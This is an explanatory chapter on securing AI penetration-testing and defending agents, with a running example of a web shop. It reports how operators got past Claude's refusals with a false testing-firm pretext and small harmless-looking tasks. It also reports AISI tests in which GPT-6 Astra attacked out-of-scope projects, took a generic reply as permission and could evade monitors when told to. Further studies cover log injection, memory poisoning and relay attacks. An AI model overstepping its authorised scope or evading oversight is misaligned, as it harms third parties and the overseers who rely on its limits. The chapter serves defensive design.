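Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described such a group in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it with high confidence to the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work.

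Claude's refusal training should have stopped this. The operators got around it by telling Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm doing defensive testing, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic eventually noticed the suspicious activity, and over the next ten days it banned the accounts and notified victims and the authorities. It then expanded its detection, built better classifiers for malicious cyber activity, and began work on spotting autonomous attacks earlier. Detection across a whole account suits this kind of attack better than refusal does, because the pattern is visible only across many requests, but it works after the attack has started.

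An honest testing firm would give the model much the same explanation as GTG-1002 did. A model that has only the text of a request must either help both or refuse both. One of OpenAI's sample requests is for a tool that bypasses a Mac's password store and reads the browser's saved cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber helped and GPT-5.6 Sol refused, but either a professional tester or a thief could have typed it.

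Classifiers have the same difficulty, and it is worse because attackers are rare. In a hypothetical example, 100 of every 100,000 security requests are malicious, and a classifier catches 95% of those while wrongly blocking 2% of the rest. It blocks 95 malicious requests and 1,998 legitimate ones, so only about one block in 22 is correct. Raising the threshold for blocking would block fewer legitimate requests but let more malicious ones through. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

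### Fewer restrictions for vetted users

Developers now try to settle the question outside the conversation, by checking who the customer is. OpenAI's scheme is called Daybreak. In November 2026 it had two tiers above ordinary access, which OpenAI describes as follows:

| Access | Who can get it | Intended work | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | Specialised cyber models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
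| Standard | Ordinary customers | Secure coding, general defence | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Vulnerability triage, malware analysis, incident response | Fewer refusals | Standard safeguards | None |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

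Individuals who apply for Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, prove their identity and use a physical security key to sign in. The key matters because a criminal who steals an approved account gets its privileges. Red has a separate approval process with stronger verification.

The shop's defending agent would fit Blue. The testing agent would probably need Red, because OpenAI lists penetration testing of live systems among the tasks Sol still refuses under Blue. However, the specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, scored below Sol on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to its sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports. The testing firm might therefore use GPT-5.6-Cyber to examine the shop and Sol to write up the results.

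Astra has tighter limits because it is OpenAI's first model at what the company calls the Critical level of cyber capability. A model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test of GPT-6 Astra without safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, placed it in a simulated company network, and the model took over the research domain in every completed run, at a median cost of $429. Nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the model an easier start than AISI had intended.

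After approval for Daybreak, an administrator must still enable the extra permissions for particular users or projects. A harness can then choose the access level for each request. On some older models, however, a request that omits this setting gets the highest level available to the project. This is the opposite of a fail-safe default, so the harness should always specify a level and request a higher one only for steps that need it.

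Daybreak customers also give up some privacy. OpenAI monitors use of the programme, and approval doesn't include zero data retention, under which the provider does not store a customer's prompts and answers. The testing agent's prompts will describe the shop's unrepaired weaknesses, so the shop and the testing firm should specify in their contract whether the model's provider may store those prompts.

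The rules also limit how a firm can sell its agent. The firm may use Daybreak to test a client's systems with the client's explicit permission, but it may not let clients use that access or build it into a product for them. OpenAI has a separate partner programme for customer-facing products, in which its engineers help build and check the safeguards.

Anthropic also varies the safeguards, offering one model in two versions, Fable and Mythos.

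Restricting access to the strongest closed models delays outsiders, but perhaps not by much. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. An attacker whom OpenAI turns away can download one of these models and retrain it to refuse less, with no provider monitoring its use.

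### Misuse inside an approved firm

Vetting customers can't show whether an employee has permission to test a particular target. The employee who adds the payment provider to the testing agent's list works for an approved firm, signs in with a genuine key and makes an ordinary request for penetration testing. OpenAI's terms forbid testing without authorisation, but they don't block the first request that breaks them.

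The testing firm and the shop have to deal with this themselves. One solution is separation of privilege, with one key at each company. The shop digitally signs the scope file with a secret key that only it holds. The harness checks the signature before each run and won't start if anyone has changed the file. An employee of the testing firm could still start a damaging test against the shop, but could not add a target without the shop's agreement.

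The signature doesn't help if the shop lists a system it doesn't own. Someone at the testing firm should check who owns every address before accepting the scope, and a hosting or payment company may have to give its own permission. The harness should record who started each run and who approved the scope, in a log that the operators can't edit. The log helps an investigator tell an employee's decision from the agent's, though it won't prevent misuse.

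### What a buyer can verify

A buyer also has to consider whether somebody tampered with the model before it arrived. With an open-weight model, the buyer can at least check the file. The publisher calculates and signs a checksum, a short value that changes if any part of the file changes, and the buyer repeats the calculation and compares the results. A match means that nobody has altered the weights since the publisher signed the checksum, but it doesn't show whether the training data was clean.

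AISI says its work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggests that poisoning a model's training data may be easier than people had believed. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of very different sizes. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, so the result doesn't show that an attacker could as easily plant an instruction to ignore the scope. But any hidden behaviour can stay dormant until its trigger appears, and a buyer who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find it by testing.

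Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, is easier to control if the buyer does it. A testing firm that tunes a model on its old reports can record where each example came from and have someone review it. But tuning can weaken the original developer's protections, so the firm should repeat its safety tests afterwards.

The buyer of a closed model cannot run any of these checks on weights or original training data, because the developer keeps both. OpenAI says little about Astra's training data beyond that the datasets are diverse and filtered. The buyer can read the system card, ask for notice of changes, and run its own tests with the same harness and access level that the agent will use. It should repeat these tests whenever the model changes, which may happen without a change of name. For example, OpenAI notes that its scores for older models may come from later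 versions than the ones it launched.

The advantage of a closed model is that its developer can watch for misuse and block accounts. The buyer of an open-weight model can inspect more of it but must do all the monitoring itself.

### The Astra simulation

A buyer should be careful about relying on the developer's tests of scope. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour.

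AISI got the opposite result on difficult security tasks. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 scenarios for *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* in response to recent incidents in which models under test had attacked real targets. Each scenario gave the model a target to break into and a list of authorised networks. The run usually began with a summary of failed attempts. The model appeared to have internet access, but other language models simulated the results of its tool calls, so it could not reach a real system. AISI turned off the cyber classifiers to study the model's own behaviour.

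Astra sometimes tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project that the target appeared to use, instead of giving up. Nobody had asked it to, and the project was outside the scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports this in 29.2% of runs for Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. It describes these as completed attacks, but AISI's category also includes attempts that the project's simulated owner blocked.

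The 29.2% comes from tests AISI ran before Astra's release, so it doesn't estimate how often the public version does this. AISI thinks OpenAI's classifiers would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. It also wrote the scenarios to provoke such attacks, so they test the model much more severely than ordinary work does. But some runs reached their limit before the model could finish, so longer runs might have produced a higher figure.

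Suspecting a simulation may also have led Astra to take risks that it would otherwise have avoided. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later ran the evaluation on eight models for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026), and Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the tool results were fabricated. Souly and colleagues accept that this suspicion may explain some of the attacks, but point out that the project was out of scope whether or not it was real. Astra also sometimes attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real.

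These results matter more to a penetration tester than to most customers. A firm with Daybreak Red gets fewer refusals from Astra, so its agent may be closer to AISI's test conditions than an ordinary user's agent is. OpenAI doesn't say which classifiers stay on under Red, so it's unclear how close.

Souly and colleagues also tried adding one sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." In the ten scenarios where Astra had behaved worst, the most severe behaviour fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The shop's agent should have that sentence in its context, since it is easy to add. But a failure rate of 8%, even in the worst scenarios, is far too high to rely on the sentence alone to protect the payment provider.

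The harness also contributed to the problem. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. The harness always replied with a standard message telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs Astra treated this as approval. A harness for unattended work should reply that permission is denied unless a person has granted it.

### Which sources of harm these safeguards address

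Refusals, classifiers and vetting mainly defend against operator misuse. They make it harder for a stranger to use a strong model for an attack, and monitoring can help the developer catch someone who lies about their purpose. These safeguards do much less to stop an employee of an approved firm who chooses an unauthorised target.

Training also offers some protection against hijacking. OpenAI reports that resistance to indirect prompt injection rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra. This is a large improvement, but even a small failure rate matters for an agent that reads hostile pages for five days. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker with 500 attempts would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and the 0.21% rate comes from automated attacks similar to those OpenAI used in training, so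 a person attacking this shop might do better or worse.

These safeguards are weakest against overreach. Vetting can't prevent it, since the user has done nothing wrong, and a classifier that has to allow penetration testing may lack information about where the client's network ends. OpenAI monitors all external use of Astra with tools for misaligned behaviour, which could catch an agent that leaves its scope. But OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when instructed to, and that its written reasoning was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. The testing firm has the signed list of addresses, so it is better placed than the model's developer to stop a request to the payment provider.

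## Protecting what the agent reads, remembers and hears from other agents

A security agent works from evidence its adversary helped write. Visitors choose some of the text in the shop's logs, such as the username they type into the login form, and whoever controls the shop's server controls the pages the testing agent reads.

An attacker can plant an instruction in what the agent reads, remembers or hears from other agents, like the product review that sends the testing agent to the payment provider. The attacker can also plant a false statement and let the agent draw the wrong conclusion from it. Most defences are designed to stop planted instructions, and false statements get past many of them.

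### Logs that the intruder helped to write

An intruder can plant text in a log with almost no effort. The shop's server records every login attempt, so a single request can contain both the attack and a message to the agent that will investigate it.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how often such messages work. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, three tasks: label a log entry as malicious or harmless, summarise it, and recommend a response. Each test condition used 200 synthetic logs, 120 of which recorded attacks and contained planted text. The text took one of four forms: a plain order to ignore earlier instructions, a false claim to speak for the security team, an imitation of the end of the log followed by a verdict, or an order made to look like encoded data.

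They compared four ways of presenting the logs. The first passed them to the model unchanged. The second put each field inside labelled tags and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The third added a filter that replaced suspicious phrases. The fourth kept the labels, dropped the filter and restricted the model to a few fixed answers. The table shows how often the planted text succeeded. The last column, calculated from their detailed results, covers only the false claims of authority and the imitated log endings.

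| Defence | Labelling | Summarising | Recommending | Average, all four forms | Average, two strongest forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 38% | 21% | 26.6% | 50.5% |
| Labelled fields | 8% | 31% | 13% | 17.3% | 33.2% |
| Labels and filter | 11% | 19% | 9% | 13.2% | 22.5% |
| Labels and fixed answers | 12% | 16% | 8% | 11.8% | 23.5% |

The overall averages overstate how well the defenses work because they include the fake encoding, which never worked, and the plain order, which rarely did. An attacker would use the other two methods. Against those, the filter and the fixed answers did about equally well, and each still let through more than one attempt in five. Pandey and Bhujang did not test the filter and the fixed answers together.

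Summaries were the weakest point. The attack that imitated the end of a log succeeded in 96% of cases without a defence and in 38% with fixed answers. In nearly all of the undefended cases, the model left the attack out or played it down without calling the event harmless, so a monitor that looks for an explicit "harmless" verdict would miss them.

These rates are poor estimates for a current agent. The study used one small, old model with no tools, and the attacker could not learn from failed attempts. Pandey and Bhujang included 80 harmless logs in each condition but report no false-alarm rate, so a defence may have scored well partly by labelling more logs malicious. Such figures also go out of date quickly. Their simulated analyst, built from older published results, predicted that the plain order would work on an undefended labeller 92% of the time, but it never worked on GPT-4o-mini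 in that task.

Larger models that can act also follow planted commands, though at very different rates. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested eight models as agents that read cloud logs and repair faults. He planted commands in 32 log entries and ran each entry five times per model, intercepting every command before it could take effect. Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command word for word in 86.2% of runs, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

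Sonnet's zero needs careful interpretation, because the model still issued a dangerous command of its own devising in 19.4% of runs on hostile logs. It issued none in 50 runs on harmless logs, so the hostile text apparently influenced it without specifying those commands. Opus issued dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs (18%) as on hostile ones (15.6%), which looks more like overreach than hijacking. Shah identified dangerous commands using unvalidated pattern matching, so small differences mean little.

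When two added sentences told the agent to report its findings and not carry out repairs, seven of the eight models obeyed the attacker's instructions in less than 2% of runs. Llama still obeyed them in 30%. The drawback is that the agent no longer repairs anything.

### Targets that return false evidence

The testing agent can be misled without any planted instruction. *ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a target's replies hide a real weakness. The agents tested Juice Shop, a practice web shop with deliberate flaws, through a proxy that relayed traffic between them. Juice Shop carried out every request normally, but in half of the runs the proxy altered selected replies before the agent saw them. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 225 matched pairs of runs.

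The three weaknesses were a shopping basket that other customers could read, a login token (a digital pass) containing a scrambled password, and SQL injection, in which a visitor gets a database to run commands typed into a form. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent obtained evidence of the weakness and wrote a report that the evidence supported.

| Weakness | What the altered reply showed | When the proxy altered it | True replies | Altered replies |
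|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable basket | The agent's own basket, empty | First two attempts | 45.3% | 40.0% |
| Password in token | A token without the password | First login | 84.0% | 58.7% |
| SQL injection | A failed login or an empty search | Every matching attempt | 44.0% | 0% |

The agents kept trying the SQL injection. They took a median of 14 more actions than in the matching honest runs, and nine more of their actions were repeats. In 19 of the 75 runs they tried a different approach, but none of those attempts produced proof, although a differently written request would still have exposed the weakness. Doubling the time limit in a separate set of 18 pairs did not help. A long run with many actions therefore doesn't show that the agent has tested something properly.

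The difference between 0% and 40% probably reflects how long the deception lasted as much as the type of weakness. The SQL deception never stopped, while the other two ended after one or two replies, after which the agent could see the truth. The experiment also used a single application, with a limit of 40 tool calls for the SQL tests. Even so, agents that received truthful replies confirmed the SQL injection in fewer than half of the runs, so a report that doesn't mention a weakness is poor evidence that the shop is safe.

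An intruder who already controls the shop's web server could use this to hide the vulnerability they used to get in. Detecting hidden instructions would not help, because the altered replies contain none. The testing firm can at least list every test in its report with the reply received, and write "not confirmed" instead of "secure". The shop can then compare a sample of those replies with records that do not pass through the web server, such as the database's own log. If the database returned another customer's order but the agent received an empty basket, something in between altered the reply. These steps add the check on the testing agent's conclusions that was missing from the component table.

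### Labels, filters and fixed choices

To stop false statements as well as instructions, a designer needs a broader definition of the attack. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) proposes that planted content is an attack when it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to settle. In one of the paper's examples, a buyer claims a refund of $1,074.99 for a damaged item, but the order record allows only $899.99. The buyer is the right source for why they want a refund but not for how much they should get. By the same reasoning, the username field in the shop's log is good evidence of what somebody typed but no evidence of whether that person is trustworthy.

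They built 90 cases of this kind in office work, software maintenance and marketplace disputes, and tested seven defences on five models. None of the cases uses security logs, but this is the closest available comparison of defences against false statements.

| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as data | 15.6% | 98.7% |
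| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after each result | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| DRIFT, filter only | An LLM removes text that conflicts with the request | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| DRIFT, complete | Also checks each tool call against a plan | 7.0% | 88.9% |
| Progent | Checks calls against rules that an LLM writes for the task | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| ARGUS | Allows a change only if the request or evidence it considers sound supports it | 9.8% | 78.9% |
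| CaMeL | Separates planning from reading and tracks where each value came from | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Labelling should start where the shop writes the log. The server receives the username from a visitor and generates the time itself, so it can label both fields before storing them. The harness then keeps the labels and converts any characters that could be mistaken for the end of a field. Labelling doesn't prevent the agent from doing any useful work, and the later defences depend on it. But it achieves little by itself, as the spotlighting result shows, because the model still reads the text and may treat it as true.

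Cleaning removes suspicious text before the model sees it. DRIFT's filter did this while barely reducing the number of completed tasks, but how well it worked depended on what the text tried to do. Attacks that named the outcome the attacker wanted succeeded 2.4% of the time, while false statements about the current situation, which can look exactly like the data around them, succeeded 12.1% of the time.

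Hostile text is especially hard to detect inside logs. Microsoft's commercial scanner caught one of Shah's 32 hostile entries, Google's caught none, and an open-source classifier caught one but also flagged a harmless entry. All three recognised the same text once he took it out of the log. An organisation that buys such a scanner should therefore test it on its own log format.

Cleaning can also destroy evidence. The planted text is a sign that somebody has tried to manipulate the agent, but the agent can't report what the filter deleted. The harness should keep the original entry for a human analyst and tell the agent that it removed something.

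Fixed choices limit the agent's answers rather than its input. If the defending agent must choose among "dismiss", "escalate" and "disable this account", a planted log entry cannot make it invent a fourth action, but can still make it pick the wrong one. When Pandey and Bhujang restricted the labelling task to fixed answers, false claims of authority succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 15% with labels alone. The restriction applies after the model has read the claim, so it cannot undo the claim's effect.

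An agent limited to three possible answers can't describe what it finds, so it can't report an unfamiliar kind of attack. It needs a further "unsure" option that sends the case to a person. Pandey and Bhujang also recommend making the model cite the fields that support any verdict of "harmless". If the fields are labelled, ordinary software can reject a verdict that cites only text a visitor wrote.

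### Fixing the plan and separating the reader

Another approach is to have the agent plan all its steps before it reads any outside text, which may be hostile. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes this plan-then-execute design. A planner writes the steps, and an executor then carries them out one at a time, with access only to the tool that the current step needs.

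For the alert about an employee's login from an unfamiliar country, the planner receives the alert type and the account number and writes four steps: fetch the account's recent logins, check whether the company knows the device, look for a password change, and then dismiss the alert, escalate it or disable the account. If a log entry contains an instruction to isolate the finance director's laptop, the agent does not act on it, because the plan has no such step and the executor does not have the tool.

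*PlanGuard* (2026) uses an isolated planner, which never sees outside text, to set out what the task should require. A checker then compares the agent's actions with that plan. The paper reports that no attack succeeded on InjecAgent, a benchmark of planted instructions meant to cause direct harm or steal data.

That result doesn't extend to false statements. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, DRIFT's plan checks and Progent's rules stopped between 0% and 9.7% of the tampered calls in the runs the researchers examined closely. The agent called the right tool at the right step but with a wrong value, so the call still matched the plan.

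The gap is worse for the defending agent, because its plan has to include the outcome an intruder most wants, which is dismissing the alert. Planted text can persuade the model to choose that outcome without breaking any rule about the plan's steps. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering, in which untrusted data can't add a path to the plan but can select an existing one.

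A fixed plan also works poorly for the testing agent, because its next test depends on the last reply. The planner can write a new plan after each discovery, but then it has to read text describing the discovery, and the attacker may have written that text.

Separating the part that reads from the part that acts deals with this more carefully, and dividing the testing agent into reader, planner and sender uses the same idea. CaMeL is the strictest version. One LLM sees only the user's request and writes a short program. When the program needs something from an untrusted page, a second LLM with no tools extracts it, and the first LLM never sees the result. The software that runs the program records where every value came from and can refuse a tool call if an important value came from the wrong place.

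Measurements of CaMeL's effect on task completion differ widely. It completed only 13.3% of the ordinary tasks in *Beyond Instruction Override*, where Zhang, Bertran and colleagues required values such as recipients and amounts to come from trusted fields. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on industrial maintenance tasks without that requirement. It lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Stronger models probably account for part of the difference. But without the requirement, CaMeL also protects less, since it stops an attacker from adding an action but lets a false value through.

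Most of the failures under CaMeL came from committing to a plan before seeing any results. In some tasks, a result revealed the need for an extra action that the program had no step for. Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a less obvious failure, in which an agent asked for data from one period, received data from a nearby period, and carried on because the program had no step to detect the substitution. A defending agent that makes this mistake could search the wrong hour, find nothing and dismiss a real attack. Software can catch this mistake by comparing the dates in the reply with the dates in the request.

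A designer can therefore use a fixed plan for alerts the team always handles the same way, but needs the looser reader-and-planner split for open-ended investigation and testing. In both cases, a value that decides the outcome should come from a source authorized to supply it.

### Memory

A hostile web page can affect only the runs that read it, unless the agent saves a note based on the page. That note can return in later runs, even after the page is gone. *The Price of Safety* (2026) explains that an agent's memory typically retrieves notes by their similarity to the current task and never checks whether to trust them. If the defending agent saves a false note that an address belongs to the shop's staff, the memory will return it whenever an alert mentions that address, which is when the note does harm.

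An attacker can tamper with an agent's memory without direct access to it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites MINJA, a 2025 attack that planted lasting records through ordinary queries alone. It also describes attacks in which the agent saves a harmful sequence of steps as a reusable procedure. The shop's testing agent could pick up such a procedure from one target and apply it to the next.

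The simplest defence is to check what the agent writes to memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) points out that an agent stores a poisoned entry because it looks like a valid fact, policy or past experience, so a scanner that looks for commands in incoming text won't stop it. A narrow rule about what the agent may store works better. In the same study, attacks succeeded much less often on OpenClaw than on HERMES, an agent that is less conservative about what it keeps. However, the comparison used one model, and the two agents may differ in other ways. The shop could let the defending agent store case numbers and verdicts that an analyst has confirmed, but no statements about who owns an address.

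Some poisoned notes will pass any check made when they are saved to memory. *MemPoison* (2026) finds that such checks can often deal with notes that are harmful on their own, but fail when the harm comes from several notes retrieved together or from a note that takes effect only under a certain condition. For example, one note might record that the testing firm works at night, and another that night-time password guessing is part of its method. Each looks reasonable, but together they make an intruder's password guessing look like part of the test. The harness therefore needs a second check when it retrieves notes and a third before the agent acts on them.

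Those later checks require a record of each note's origin. Software, not the model, attaches the source to each note, so the agent can treat a note taken from a visitor's text differently from one that an analyst entered. Keeping the source attached is difficult. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) identifies three ways an attacker can obscure it: the agent summarises the text, a trusted tool repeats it, or the attacker plants several entries that seem to confirm one another.

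Testing agents summarise a lot. T Y and Nath describe HackSynth, a testing agent that has no persistent memory and continually summarises its own history. If a summary omits where its information came from, the agent can't distinguish a sentence it read on the target's web page from its own findings, even within a single run.

The remedy is to give a summary the trust level of its least trusted source, and to raise that level only when an independent source confirms the content. Three log entries that one visitor could have written count as one source. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* reports that, on its own benchmark of eight models, existing defences let through up to 68% of the attacks that disguise a note's origin. The paper's design, which binds the origin to the note when the agent writes it, let through none, with no loss of legitimate work. However, those are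 the designers' figures for their own system. Nearly everything the defending agent reads contains some visitor text, so in practice many of its notes would stay at the lowest trust level until a person reviewed them.

Expiry limits how long a bad note can do damage. A note about the testing firm's addresses should disappear when the five-day engagement ends. There is little evidence on how well expiry works in general, and *MemPoison* leaves fading memories to future research. An attacker can plant the note again after it expires. A short expiry period also helps an intruder who waits for weeks between steps, because the agent will no longer have its notes on the earlier steps. The full logs should therefore stay searchable after the notes have gone.

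A testing firm with several clients also has to keep its notes on each client separate. Otherwise the shop's weaknesses could turn up in another client's run, and a page planted by one client's attacker could mislead the agent at the next client. The firm can give each engagement its own store and a fresh agent. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang and colleagues go further and propose a new, disposable agent for each task. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, their design and its filters reduced the average attack success rate from 44.4% to 4.3%, while the completion of ordinary tasks fell from 83.8% to 82.0%. Those tests did not carry memories from one client to another, so they are only indirect evidence for separating clients. Separation also stops the agent from learning across engagements, but someone at the firm can copy general lessons over after removing anything that identifies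 a client.

### Messages between agents

When several agents share the work, each one also reads what the others write, so it first needs to know who sent a message. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes connections on which both sides prove their identity, and message signatures that stay valid when a message passes through several agents. These measures stop an outsider from impersonating an agent or altering a message on the way.

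Authenticating messages doesn't help when the genuine agent has been hijacked. If a planted log entry fools the agent that reads the logs, that agent will sign its false report with its own valid key, and the receiver's check will succeed. *MESA* (2026) notes that authentication cannot establish whether the sender is still uncompromised or whether its content is true.

Even agents that resist hijacking individually can fail as a team. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked the team to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database. Nobody forged anything, and every agent followed its own rules, but the coordinator put the summary, which contained the planted instruction, into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so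 it followed the instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

Their repair uses two channels. The coordinator writes its instruction in the first channel, and the software keeps out anything derived from a tool's output. The data travels in the second channel with its origin attached, and the receiving agent's planner can't read it. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the two channels. Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL on each agent had crossed between agents in the way described above.

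The difference between 0.2% and zero is small, and the benchmark was not very demanding, since GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without protection. The further drop in completed maintenance tasks was also small, at 3.2 percentage points on average and 0.85 for the two strongest models. The security argument covers teams in which each agent takes orders from a single superior. It does not yet cover agents that talk as equals or write to a shared store, as the four alert-triage agents in AIDA do. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that a shared network or application can carry messages between agents even when the designers provided no link between them.

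For a team without such software, the rule is to trust relayed content no more than its original source. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) similarly recommends that a message remain a limited contribution and not control the agent that receives it. Filtering each agent's input separately is not enough. According to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), an attack can still spread when one agent rephrases a malicious instruction as a legitimate task for another. A filter may miss the new wording, but an origin label would still show where the content came from.

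Agents should also delegate less authority than they hold. The shop's coordinating agent may be able to disable accounts, but the agent it asks to search the logs needs permission only to search one account's logs for the length of one investigation. Delegation tokens, digital permits that list what the holder may do, can include these limits. If the log-searching agent is then hijacked, it can still send a false report, but it can't disable accounts.

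These restrictions also make it harder for agents to cooperate. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* cites earlier research in which defences that slowed the spread of malicious instructions also made the agents work together less well. An agent that distrusts every message has to repeat the other agents' work, which leaves little benefit in using several agents.

### One hostile log entry

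Suppose an intruder guesses passwords on the shop's login page during the week of the penetration test. The intruder enters a statement in the username field saying that the security team has approved this traffic as part of the test. The statement is plausible because a test is under way, and it contains no instruction. The table shows how the statement moves through the defending agent.

| Stage | Defence | Does it stop the false statement? |
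|---|---|---|
| The server logs the attempt | Labels the username as visitor text | No, but later checks use the label |
| The harness prepares the context | Filter for suspicious text | Perhaps; it could easily miss a calm statement in a log |
| A reader extracts the facts | Fixed fields: address, account, number of failures | Yes, because no field records permission, unless the reader fills in a wrong value |
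| The agent investigates | Plan written before reading | Only if the aim is a new action; dismissal is already in the plan |
| The agent proposes to dismiss the alert | Software looks up the address in the test agreement | Yes, because the intruder's address is not there |
| The agent saves a note | Origin label, rule on what it may store, expiry | Yes, for later runs |
| The agent informs a second agent | Signature | No, because the sender is genuine |
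| The second agent receives the report | Separate channel for data, with its origin | Yes, as an instruction; the second agent may still believe it |

The lookup is the strongest of these because it relies on a document that the intruder cannot change. For it to work, the shop needs to record in the agreement both the testing firm's own addresses and the systems the firm may test.

An intruder who has broken into the testing firm's computer would pass the lookup, since the traffic would come from the right address. But the agreement allows the testers to use only two test accounts, so the software can refer any password guessing against other accounts to a person, whatever address it comes from.

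## Enforcing least privilege on tool use

The lookup that caught the false log entry compared an address with a written agreement, and software can check every tool call the same way. This requires a written policy stating what the agent may do and a policy engine, which is ordinary software that allows or denies each call by those rules without using a language model to decide.

Most agents start with far more privilege than they use. Sidik and Rokach (2026), in *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, measured this on the open-source assistant OpenClaw, which offers every session at least 15 tools, including one that runs arbitrary commands. Summarising a document required only one tool. Over 500 automated tasks, the agents used about 5% of the available tools on average, and a hijacked agent can misuse any of the rest.

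### Five levels of privilege

A designer can cut privilege at five levels: which tools the model can see, whether it may use a tool at this step, which arguments it may give, how much output comes back, and what a sub-agent inherits. For the shop's testing agent, they could look like this:

| Level | Rule for the testing agent | Example of what it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | Page requests, port scans and notes, but no email | A planted review has the agent email its findings to an outsider |
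| Use at this step | Change an order only after creating a test order | The agent edits a real order because it has no other to try |
| Arguments | Sixteen addresses, two accounts, test orders | A scan of 203.0.113.20 |
| Output | Only records that belong to the test accounts | A real customer's address enters the model's context |
| Inheritance | One kind of action, for one test, for ten minutes | A hijacked sub-agent uses the whole scope |

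Hiding a tool from the model prevents its use only if the harness also rejects calls to it, since a model can guess a tool's name or read it on a web page.

Most of this agent's protection comes from checking the arguments of its tool calls, and these checks are easy to get slightly wrong. The shop's checkout redirects customers to the payment provider, so a request to an authorised page can end at a forbidden address. The request tool should therefore stop at each redirect and submit the new address as a new call. It should also check the IP address before connecting, because whoever controls the name shop.example.com can point it at another machine.

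For the last level, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) traces authority from the user through the operator, the main agent and any sub-agents to the tool. In a well-built system, that authority only shrinks along the way. A sub-agent's valid credential identifies who is making a request but doesn't show that the shop delegated the requested action.

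### A policy for the shop

The five levels lead to a policy of nine rules. The speeds and quantities are illustrative.

1. Deny any call that no rule below allows. A denial always overrides a permission.
2. Allow page requests to shop.example.com and to 203.0.113.0 through 203.0.113.15, signed in as test account A or B or not signed in, at up to five a second.
3. Deny requests for the admin panel.
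4. Deny requests for an order unless account A or B created it.
5. Allow port scans of the same sixteen addresses, one address at a time.
6. Allow changes to the records of accounts A and B, up to 50 a day.
7. Remove other customers' records from every reply before the model sees it, and tell the model that they appeared.
8. Let a sub-agent inherit the permission in rule 2, 5 or 6, but only one of them, for one test and at most ten minutes. It may not pass the permission on.
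9. End every permission after five days, or earlier if the shop withdraws it.

Rule 4 still permits the most important test, in which account B tries to open account A's order. Rule 7 is also necessary because a search page can return other people's orders when nobody asked for them.

Under Rule 3, the agent cannot test whether an ordinary customer can open the admin panel. Penetration tests normally check this, so the report will have to list it as untested.

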